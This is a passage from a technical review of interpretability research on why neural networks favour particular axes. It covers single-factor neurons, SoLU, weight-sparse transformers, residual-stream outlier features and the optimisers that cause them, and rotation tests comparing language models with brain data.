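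The energy in this example would also be 2/3 if the neurons split the factors themselves, or any other rotation of them, into positive and negative parts. Aligned and mixed codes then have the same energy, so the rotational ambiguity returns. The theorem explains what favors alignment among linear codes, but it doesn't cover networks that use their ReLUs to switch neurons on and off, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

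Other theoretical work studies what determines the responses of single neurons. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) asks when all networks that optimally implement the same function must have the same single-neuron responses. It also relies on nonnegative activity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) notes that many identifiability results recover latents only up to a linear transformation, and so predict neurons that respond to mixtures of latents. It adds uniqueness guarantees for nonnegative codes to explain how selective neurons can also be optimal.

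### Which constraints the networks needed

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data made from six independent, uniform factors. One network with a single linear hidden layer received an orthogonal mixture of the factors and had to predict another linear mixture. With penalties on negative activity, energy and large weights, its hidden neurons split into separate groups, one for each factor. Removing any one of these penalties made individual neurons mix factors again. The same was true of linear autoencoders that reconstructed 50 observed mixtures, and of deep autoencoders trained on nonlinear mixtures.

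Depth mattered when the network had to undo a distortion. In a ReLU network with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures of them. When the researchers cubed each input but kept the targets the same, only the later layers separated the factors. Their explanation is that the early layers must first undo the cubing, and until then their activity cannot be linear in the factors.

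ReLU also switches many neurons off, so the researchers tested whether sparsity alone produces the alignment. They used a standard sparsity penalty, the sum of absolute activities, and it did not align the neurons with the factors at any strength they tried. In two dimensions, activities with the same penalty form a diamond, while two independent uniform factors fill a square. The square fits the diamond best when its corners lie on the neuron axes, and each neuron then mixes the two factors equally. The peaked priors of Stühmer and colleagues favoured the wrong orientation on dSprites for the same geometric reason.

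When exactly one of six categories was present at a time, however, the sparsity penalty separated them into different neurons, as did nonnegativity combined with energy costs. Whether sparsity aligns neurons with single factors therefore depends on the data. A feature such as "this text is in German" is usually absent, unlike position or size, which always have some value.

In the VAE experiment, Whittington and colleagues tested nonnegativity on latents instead of hidden neurons. They applied a ReLU to the means produced by the encoder of a β-VAE, trained the model on Shapes3D and found that its mutual information gap rose. They did not need to add an energy penalty, because the KL term already contains the squared mean of each latent. Rotating the latents normally leaves the sum of these squares unchanged, but the ReLU makes it depend on their orientation, so the same mechanism can act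 on both latents and hidden neurons.

Adding a penalty on the decoder's weights generally gave higher scores than any of their β-VAEs, with good reconstructions, on both Shapes3D and dSprites. But the standard VAE objective already favours some orientations through the encoder's noise, so nonnegativity was not the only influence in these models. Nonnegative means are also an odd match for a Gaussian prior centered on zero, as the researchers acknowledge.

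### Factors that reach their extremes together

The argument works with a weaker assumption than independence. A mixed neuron uses more energy because its baseline has to cover the worst combination of factors. If that combination never occurs, the baseline can be lower. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, used this to work out which data sets favor single-factor neurons.

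They compare a neuron that mixes two factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with two neurons that carry the same terms separately. If the factors are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the variances cancel out of the comparison. The mixed neuron then uses less energy when

$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

where $b$ is its baseline and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are those of the separate neurons. If both factors can reach their minimum at once, $b = b_1 + b_2$ and the mixed neuron always costs more.

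To see what a missing corner does, take two factors that each range from −1 to 1 but are never both −1. The following data set has means of zero and no correlation:

| $(s_1, s_2)$ | Number of observations | Mixed neuron, $s_1 + s_2 + 1$ | Separate neurons, $s_1 + 1$ and $s_2 + 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 and 2 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 8 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

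The lowest value of $s_1 + s_2$ is −1, so a baseline of 1 is enough for the mixed neuron. Its average energy is 2.33, compared with 3.33 for the two separate neurons. If the pair (−1, −1) occurred even once in a million observations, the mixed neuron would need a baseline of 2 and its average energy would rise to about 5.33. The separate neurons would then use less energy again, although the statistics of the data would have barely changed.

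The full theorem concerns linear autoencoders with nonnegative activity and penalties on activity and weights. For two factors with mean zero, each oriented so that it extends at least as far above zero as below, the best code has one factor per neuron if every mixture with nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfies

$$\big(\min[w_1s_1 + w_2s_2]\big)^2 + 2w_1w_2\,\mathbb{E}[s_1s_2] \;>\; (w_1\min s_1)^2 + (w_2 \min s_2)^2$$

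If a single mixture violates the inequality, at least some neurons in the best code are mixed, whatever the strength of the weight penalty. When both factors range from −1 to 1 and all four combinations of these extremes occur, the inequality reduces to $|w_1w_2| + w_1w_2\,\mathbb{E}[s_1s_2] > 0$, which holds for any correlation except a perfect one. Strongly dependent factors can therefore still get separate neurons.

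A round cloud of data has no corners, and its lowest value is the same along every direction. If the factors are also uncorrelated, the two sides are therefore equal for every mixture, and the energy cost has no preferred axes. This is the isotropic prior problem in another form.

In one test of the theorem, Dorrell and colleagues removed a single critical data point, and the best code changed from neurons that each encode one factor to neurons that mix factors. Across many data sets, their inequalities predicted which codes would mix, while a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

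Their theorem, like the corrected theorem of Whittington and colleagues, assumes a linear code, so they also trained nonlinear networks. One received images with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. With ReLU and energy penalties, the network used separate neurons for region and position when the two were independent. Removing the corners from the range of combinations caused severe mixing. Removing the diagonal did not, and adding correlations that kept the corners caused much less mixing at the same level of dependence. A nonlinear autoencoder behaved similarly. The condition on the range thus seems to hold as a trend in nonlinear networks, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

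The same idea may explain why grid cells, brain cells that track an animal's location, shift their activity towards rewarded places in some experiments but not in others. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to whether location and reward varied independently over their full ranges. In a model by Whittington and colleagues, grid-like cells shifted towards objects only if the objects always stayed in the same places.

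### SoLU and the features that escaped it

These theorems concern a few factors and enough neurons to represent them. A language model may have far more features than neurons, which gives it a reason to let neurons share features, a strategy called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to counter it by changing the activation function of the MLP layers. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each input by its share in a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

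$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In SoLU, large inputs take most of the softmax weight and suppress the smaller ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have equal length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. A feature therefore produces a much stronger signal if it lies along one neuron than if it is spread over four.

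On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. They then compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1 to 64 layers. Some of the researchers served as evaluators and looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

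In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the activation function accounted for only part of the gain.

SoLU shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but the LayerNorm's rescaling can enlarge them again if no strong aligned feature is active at the same time. The evaluators looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where such features are nearly invisible.

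One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the loss and recovery of performance, which suggests that the model needed features not aligned with neurons. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure too, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active can respond to many things when weakly active.

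A hard limit on the number of active neurons would block this escape, because a zero stays zero when rescaled. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and let only the eight most active in each layer pass on a signal for any token. To score a neuron, a language model described the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new texts. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for one of the same width, so most of the gain came from the limit on active neurons rather than from the width.

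Sparsity pushed single neurons towards single features here, although it had not done so for the six uniform factors. The features of stories are probably more like categories, since most are absent from most sentences. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to reach the same loss.

### Weights that are mostly zero

Sparse weights can favor particular axes too, including those of the residual stream, which an ordinary transformer leaves free to rotate. Suppose a neuron reads only one of a stream's 2,048 coordinates, so it has one nonzero input weight. After a random rotation of the stream, the neuron would need about 2,048 nonzero weights to compute the same thing. A model that must keep nearly all its weights at zero cannot rotate its stream this way.

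Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code under this constraint. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 ended up nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many of them. The models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at several points, including where layers read from the stream and write to it. This also singles out axes, so the alignment may not come from the weights alone.

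To test whether the models had become easier to interpret, the researchers wrote 20 small prediction tasks and searched for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could still perform them. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that performed similarly on code.

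One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string. It begins with two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive for either kind of opening mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit uses only nine connections, and each of these two neurons has a meaning that a person can state.

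Only some parts of the circuits had one meaning across all the training data. In harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several neurons that also had other functions. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers, adds that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

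Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled single nonzero weights rather than selecting them by task. They set each weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested whether the rule accounted for most of the weight's effect on new text. It did so reliably for 15% of the weights in one of the models from Gao and colleagues, and for 0.4% in an ordinary language model. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same architecture, trained on the same simple stories, where the rates were 9.6% with sparse weights and 1.5% without. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no simple description.

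Whittington and colleagues found that sparse weights did not align neurons with factors in their small networks, probably because their data mixed all the factors at random, so the connections would be equally dense in every orientation. Sparse weights can favor an axis only if the right choice of axes makes the connections sparse. Zheng and colleagues' method for recovering latents relies on the same assumption.

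The main obstacle to using weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with comparable abilities. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely to match the most capable models, but they also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two. In one case, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The map turned this signal, which occupied one coordinate in the sparse model, into a direction in the ordinary one.

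## Favoured axes in the residual stream, where no operation singles them out

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream of a transformer, so in theory its coordinates should be no more special than random directions. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has components of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so in a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature of strength 36 along a random direction would change a typical coordinate by about 1.

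In large trained transformers, however, Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. These outlier dimensions appear in smaller models too. Elhage and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, counting any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *From Attention to Activation* that the same coordinates stand out whatever the text, and that the most extreme values occur at the first token.

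Much of the evidence about the origin of outliers comes from engineers who want to remove them because they make quantisation less accurate. Quantisation stores numbers with few bits, and these have to cover the whole range of values, so one huge coordinate leaves little precision for the others.

### Why random directions give a kurtosis of 3

A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treated the coordinates $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ of one token's vector as samples from a distribution. If $\mu$ is their mean, the kurtosis is

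$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\Big)^2}$$

The kurtosis is 1 if half the coordinates are 1 and half are −1, 3 for a Gaussian, and about $d$ if only one coordinate is nonzero. Because of the fourth power, a single value can dominate it. If 1,279 coordinates contain standard Gaussian noise and one more is 30, the kurtosis is about 219.

If the residual stream has no favoured axes, the kurtosis across its coordinates should be 3, the value for a Gaussian. We can draw a random direction by sampling every component independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length one, because an isotropic Gaussian is the same in every direction. The components of a random direction therefore look like Gaussian samples. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so its coordinates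 also look Gaussian, however strong any one feature is. In the example with the value of 30, a random rotation spreads that value over all the coordinates, contributing about 0.84 in magnitude to each, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3 throughout the model. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3.

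A kurtosis above 3 means that the axes are favoured, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out, since features that lie along the axes could have Gaussian strengths. Kurtosis also depends only on the sizes of the coordinates, so a high value is no evidence that any of them has a meaning. Nor is it evidence that many coordinates are special, since one of the 1,280 was enough to produce a kurtosis of 219 in the example.

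### Ruling out the forward pass

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate learned scale to each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for the whole vector, so the operation is the same in any rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails. The outliers can therefore arise without LayerNorm's dependence on the axes.

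Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had proposed another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Floating-point numbers lose accuracy when a large number is added to a small one, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in different coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues took the trained model with the new normalisation and rotated every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. On average, the loss rose only slightly from its baseline of 3.02 nats, and by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The trained model evidently does not need its original axes, even with rounding errors.

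Precision might still matter during training, when gradients vary over many orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer receives $Rs$ instead of the stream's vector $s$, and multiplies its output by $R^\top$ before adding it to the stream. All the layers then compute in one set of axes, while the stream stores its vectors in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share axes.

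Both models reached the same loss as the baseline within about a billion tokens, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the rotated vectors that the layers received had tails about as heavy as the baseline's. The outliers had moved with the weights, whereas outliers caused by the way the stream stores numbers should have stayed in the stream's own axes. In the model with independent rotations, the vectors that the layers received had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers. So it seems that a single layer has a small effect and that large outliers form only when many layers work in the same axes.

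This made precision an unlikely cause, although Elhage and colleagues did not consider the evidence conclusive. The strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes was the Adam optimiser, which treats each weight separately in the basis in which the computer stores it. They concluded by elimination that Adam was probably the cause, but left open the possibility of a mechanism nobody had thought of.

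### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights $w$ by a fixed multiple of the gradient $g$, so the new weights are $w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If we rotate the weights to $Uw$ and adjust the rest of the network to match, the gradient becomes $Ug$, and the new weights are

$$Uw - \eta\,Ug = U(w - \eta g)$$

The result is a rotated version of the weights we would have had anyway. The rotation makes no difference to the model at any later step, with or without momentum (a running average of past gradients).

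Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by $-\eta\,m/(\sqrt{v} + \epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the first step, $m$ is in effect the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ its absolute value, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size.

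Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves them in proportion to (3, 4), while Adam moves them in proportion to (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves in proportion to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Adam's step therefore changes direction only because we described the same weights with different coordinates.

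This makes Adam a possible cause, but it does not explain why a few coordinates become enormous. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models acted on outlier coordinates, so the optimiser must have given these weights unusually large updates. It is still not fully clear why it does so.

### Changing the optimiser

In an experiment cited by *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantise, researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with gradient descent plus momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

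These optimisers differ in more than their treatment of the axes, so a stricter test should keep Adam's scaling and change only the basis it operates in. Kaul and colleagues did this with OrthoAdam, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated basis and then rotates the step back. They trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early language model. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The optimiser RMSProp shares Adam's scaling but averages only the squared gradients.

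| Optimiser | Scales in the normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One in total | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One in total | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum (8 times longer) | One in total | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One in total | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
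| OrthoAdam | One in total | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

Running Adam in a rotated basis lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3 and barely affected perplexity. This is the best evidence that outliers come from Adam's dependence on the axes rather than from its speed or its use of adaptive steps as such.

However, the last two rows show that Adam is not the only possible cause. When each coordinate had its own normalisation scale, the outliers came back under OrthoAdam. The next matrix could absorb these scales, but each is a trainable number attached to one coordinate, so training can still treat the axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate scales but kept Adam, and their outliers remained. In these models, either Adam or the separate scales can produce outliers without the other.

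The softmax matters for a different reason: it makes a head's weights on the tokens sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Most of the weight then usually goes to the first token, which all later tokens can attend to. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the softmax's denominator, which allows a head to attend to almost nothing. In longer training runs with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, the average kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 at later ones, so most of the remaining outliers belonged to a single token.

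The two changes sometimes reduce kurtosis only when combined. In a small model with the architecture of Llama 2, the kurtosis at later tokens was 170 with neither change, 181 with only the new softmax, 170 with only OrthoAdam, and 6.9 with both. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes lowered it from 352 to 3.0, and perplexity was 13.3 with them and 13.4 without.

### Outliers and similar inputs

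Running Adam in a learned, rotated basis also reduces outlier features. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested SOAP, an optimiser that does this with a basis derived from the gradients and updated during training. They measured outliers with a version of kurtosis calculated from each coordinate's root-mean-square value over many inputs, which has a minimum of 1. In a model with 125 million parameters, SOAP reduced this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Raising Adam's $\epsilon$, which makes the steps depend less on each weight's own history, reduced it to 43.6. In a model with a different form of attention, SOAP reduced it only from 28.8 to 16.7.

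Removing the normalisation layers also helped, even with Adam. To compensate for their removal, He and colleagues shrank each layer's contribution to the stream and controlled the size of the attention scores. At the same settings, kurtosis was 12.0 with Adam and 1.2 with SOAP. In models with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged more than 600 in the standard architecture but stayed under 10 in the one without normalisation layers, which reached about the same loss. They attribute the extreme outliers of large language models to an interaction between normalisation and the optimiser.

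Part of their explanation is an identity. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If $K$ is their version of kurtosis, then

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha, \beta} (XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side sums the squared dot products between the vectors for all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Rotation does not change this sum, which is large when the model represents all inputs in a similar way. The left-hand side splits the same total into an outlier term and a term for correlations between coordinates, and rotation can shift the total from one term to the other. A large component shared by the vectors for all inputs can therefore appear as a few outlier coordinates or as many correlated ones, depending on the axes.

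In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, in the layer where the inputs' vectors were most alike. The average correlation between the vectors peaked there at above 0.8. This raises two separate questions: why the vectors share a large component, and why that component lies along an axis.

The distinction helps with a disagreement in the 2026 literature. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, trace outliers to parts of the architecture, including the softmax and the gated MLP. They followed two kinds of model through training and found that large values first jump between coordinates and later settle in a small, fixed set of them. *S2D* concludes that the extreme magnitudes are preventable side effects of the optimiser, while *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*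 (2026) argues that training needs the rescaling that outliers cause.

Normalisation divides by the vector's length, so a model could get such rescaling from a long vector in any direction. In the 350-million-parameter model that Kaul and colleagues trained with both changes, the largest coordinate at later tokens still averaged 333, although the kurtosis was only 3.1. Its vectors were long because many coordinates contributed to their length. The architecture may well make large activations necessary without requiring them to lie along single axes.

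### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a whole. We can write the matrix of averaged gradients as $M = ASB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the singular values. Muon's step is approximately proportional to $AB^\top$, which is $M$ with its singular values set to 1. If rotations $P$ and $Q$ turn $M$ into $PMQ$, the step becomes $P(AB^\top)Q$, so it rotates in the same way as $M$ and Muon has no preferred axes.

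Models trained with Muon usually still use Adam for some parameters. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives embeddings and biases as typical examples. Embeddings are the tokens' initial vectors in the residual stream, so Adam can still influence the stream's axes.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with a single-scale RMSNorm and a learned matrix applied to the embeddings. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. The run shows that a model can train at this scale without outliers, but the low kurtosis is the result of all three changes together. Muon may not be solely responsible, since separate normalisation scales were enough to bring outliers back under OrthoAdam.

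Switching to Muon after pretraining has much less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam and Muon on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, slightly higher kurtosis on two and about the same on the other two. This is probably because the axes had already formed. An optimiser without preferred axes tends neither to create outliers nor to remove them.

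These results matter for interpretability because developers are adopting Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu AI used it to pretrain GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4. The favoured axes in older models' residual streams may be weaker or absent in these newer models.

### Matching units across networks

Kurtosis can show that a coordinate is large, but not whether it responds to anything in particular. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions represent nothing, since the same ones are large for every text. We can test whether the axes carry information by checking whether units in two networks respond to the same inputs, then rotating one network's representation to see if the agreement falls.

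*Soft Matching Distance*, which introduced this test for vision networks, needed a score that also works for networks of different widths. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the responses of units in two networks with $N_x$ and $N_y$ units, the score is

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j)$$

The entries of $P$ are nonnegative. Each row sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$. When the networks are equally wide, this amounts to pairing their units one to one and averaging the correlations of the pairs. Otherwise, a unit can split its weight among several partners.

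Matching each unit to its best partner is simpler than soft matching, but it favours wide networks. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, with no correlation between them, and network Z contains copies of all six. Under best-partner matching, X and Y both match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z.

The paper also tests partial rotations of the axes. Any rotation $Q$ has fractional powers $Q^\alpha$, which run from no rotation at $\alpha = 0$ to the full rotation at $\alpha = 1$. If $Q$ turns a plane by 90 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns it by 45. In image classifiers, agreement fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased, in both early and late layers. The paper suggests ReLU as the likely reason. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) also reports consistent axes in sensory areas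 of the brain, both between people and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

Shared axes may also help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers to match or avoid the representation of a reference network at a chosen layer. Those trained to match it were more accurate than those trained to avoid it, for every layer tested, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. But their measure of agreement depends on the overall geometry of the representation as well as its axes, so a network trained to avoid the reference might lose useful information along with useful axes.

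### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models, where ReLU cannot be the direct explanation. The models include three sizes of Mamba, which is not a transformer. They gave each model 627 sentences and averaged the stream's vectors over the tokens of each sentence, leaving out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token. These tokens often had enormous vectors that inflated the results.

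For each coordinate of one model, de Varda and colleagues used part of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of another model, then measured that pair's correlation on the held-out sentences. This is the free-choice score, which favours wide networks, but the bias matters little here because rotating a representation does not change its width.

Every pair included Pythia-160M, a small open model. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 in the models' own axes to 0.25. The difference before rounding was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the correlation fell in all 12 pairs. One pair consisted of two Pythia-160M models trained from different random seeds. Their correlation was higher, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs. Sharing an architecture evidently makes two models' representations more similar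 without aligning their axes much more closely.

The researchers used the same test to compare the coordinates with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is.

| Target | Average loss of correlation after rotation | Cases with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
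| Brain responses, experiment with 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, experiment with 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

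The correlations with the brain were low to begin with, at 0.065 and 0.071, partly because the scans were noisy. The result for the smaller brain experiment also becomes marginal if the matching ignores negative correlations.

The best rotation in de Varda and colleagues' search beat the model's own axes for every model and target. The margin was wide except on the brain data. A single rotation per layer worked about as well for all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. On grammaticality, for instance, the shared rotation reached an average correlation of 0.782.

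This comparison needs some care because the search fits the rotation to the targets, while the model's own axes were not fitted to them. The 16 tasks involve only 23 quantities, and a stream has hundreds of dimensions or more, so there is room to give each quantity its own axis. The result shows that single directions can carry these properties well and that the model's coordinates mostly do not point along them. It does not show that the model's coordinates miss some natural set of axes.

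### When the gap appears

Before training, the weights are random and the architecture favours no coordinate of the stream, so rotation should make no difference. De Varda and colleagues checked this with pairs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models in each pair differed only in random seed and data order. At the start of training, the average gap between the original and rotated axes was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. After 143,000 steps the average was 0.014, and the gap had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000.

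The gap does not simply follow the overall agreement between the models. At every model size except the smallest, agreement in the original axes peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then dropped and partly recovered, while the gap kept growing slowly.

This timing suggests that training is the main source, as with the outliers, and de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible here too. Adam separately scales the update to each output weight of an MLP layer, and these weights determine how much each neuron adds to each coordinate of the stream. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same things they do. The architecture gives the neurons privileged axes, and they can resemble neurons in other models, so the stream's coordinates would come to resemble each other across models as well.

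No one has yet confirmed this chain of causes. An optimiser could produce outliers by making some coordinates large, without making any of them respond to the same sentences as a coordinate in another model. Running the rotation test on pairs of models trained with OrthoAdam or Muon would help to settle the question. If the gap disappeared along with the outliers, Adam would be the likely cause of both.

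### What a small but regular effect supports

If the coordinates were completely arbitrary, the expected gap would be zero, so even a small gap is evidence against that view if it is consistent enough. The statistical test gave $p = 0.0005$, the lowest value possible with 12 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because they all share Pythia-160M, but the comparisons with brains and linguistic properties do not depend on that model. The average gap was also positive for all eight targets at each of four depths. Together, these results are good evidence that the axes of these models are not arbitrary.

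The gap is much weaker evidence that we can interpret single coordinates. A correlation of 0.27 means that a coordinate accounts for about 7% of the variance of its best match in another model, compared with about 6% for random directions, whose correlation is 0.25. Most of the agreement between single coordinates would therefore appear between random directions too. Even a small gap shows up regularly because each score is an average over hundreds of coordinates, several layers and ten random rotations, which removes most of the noise.

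The average also does not show how the gain is spread across coordinates. A mean gain of 0.021 could come from every coordinate gaining 0.021, or from one coordinate in 20 gaining 0.42 while the others gain nothing. Single coordinates would be worth examining only in the second case, where a researcher would have good reason to look for the few that recur.

Another measurement suggests that the information is at least somewhat concentrated. De Varda and colleagues trained linear readouts to predict each linguistic property from the stream and calculated the kurtosis of the readout's weights. The kurtosis was higher in every model's own axes than after random rotations, so the readouts relied more heavily on a few coordinates. They had first given all coordinates the same variance, so the outliers' size does not explain the difference. They propose that this concentration could reduce interference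 between features, but did not test this.

The preference is stronger in vision. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks and in the sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They speculate that language requires the same vector to carry many kinds of information at once, from word endings to the topic of a conversation, which would make it inefficient to reserve an axis for each.

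## From polysemantic neurons to learned directions

Favoured axes are of limited use in a layer with more features than axes. Many interpretability researchers turned from reading neurons to learning directions because they think that neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, that features are directions, and that a layer has more features than neurons. A layer with $m$ neurons has only $m$ axes, however we rotate them, so no choice of axes can give every feature its own. To read all the features, researchers have to learn an overcomplete set of directions, one with more directions than the space has dimensions.

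### How secure are the premises?

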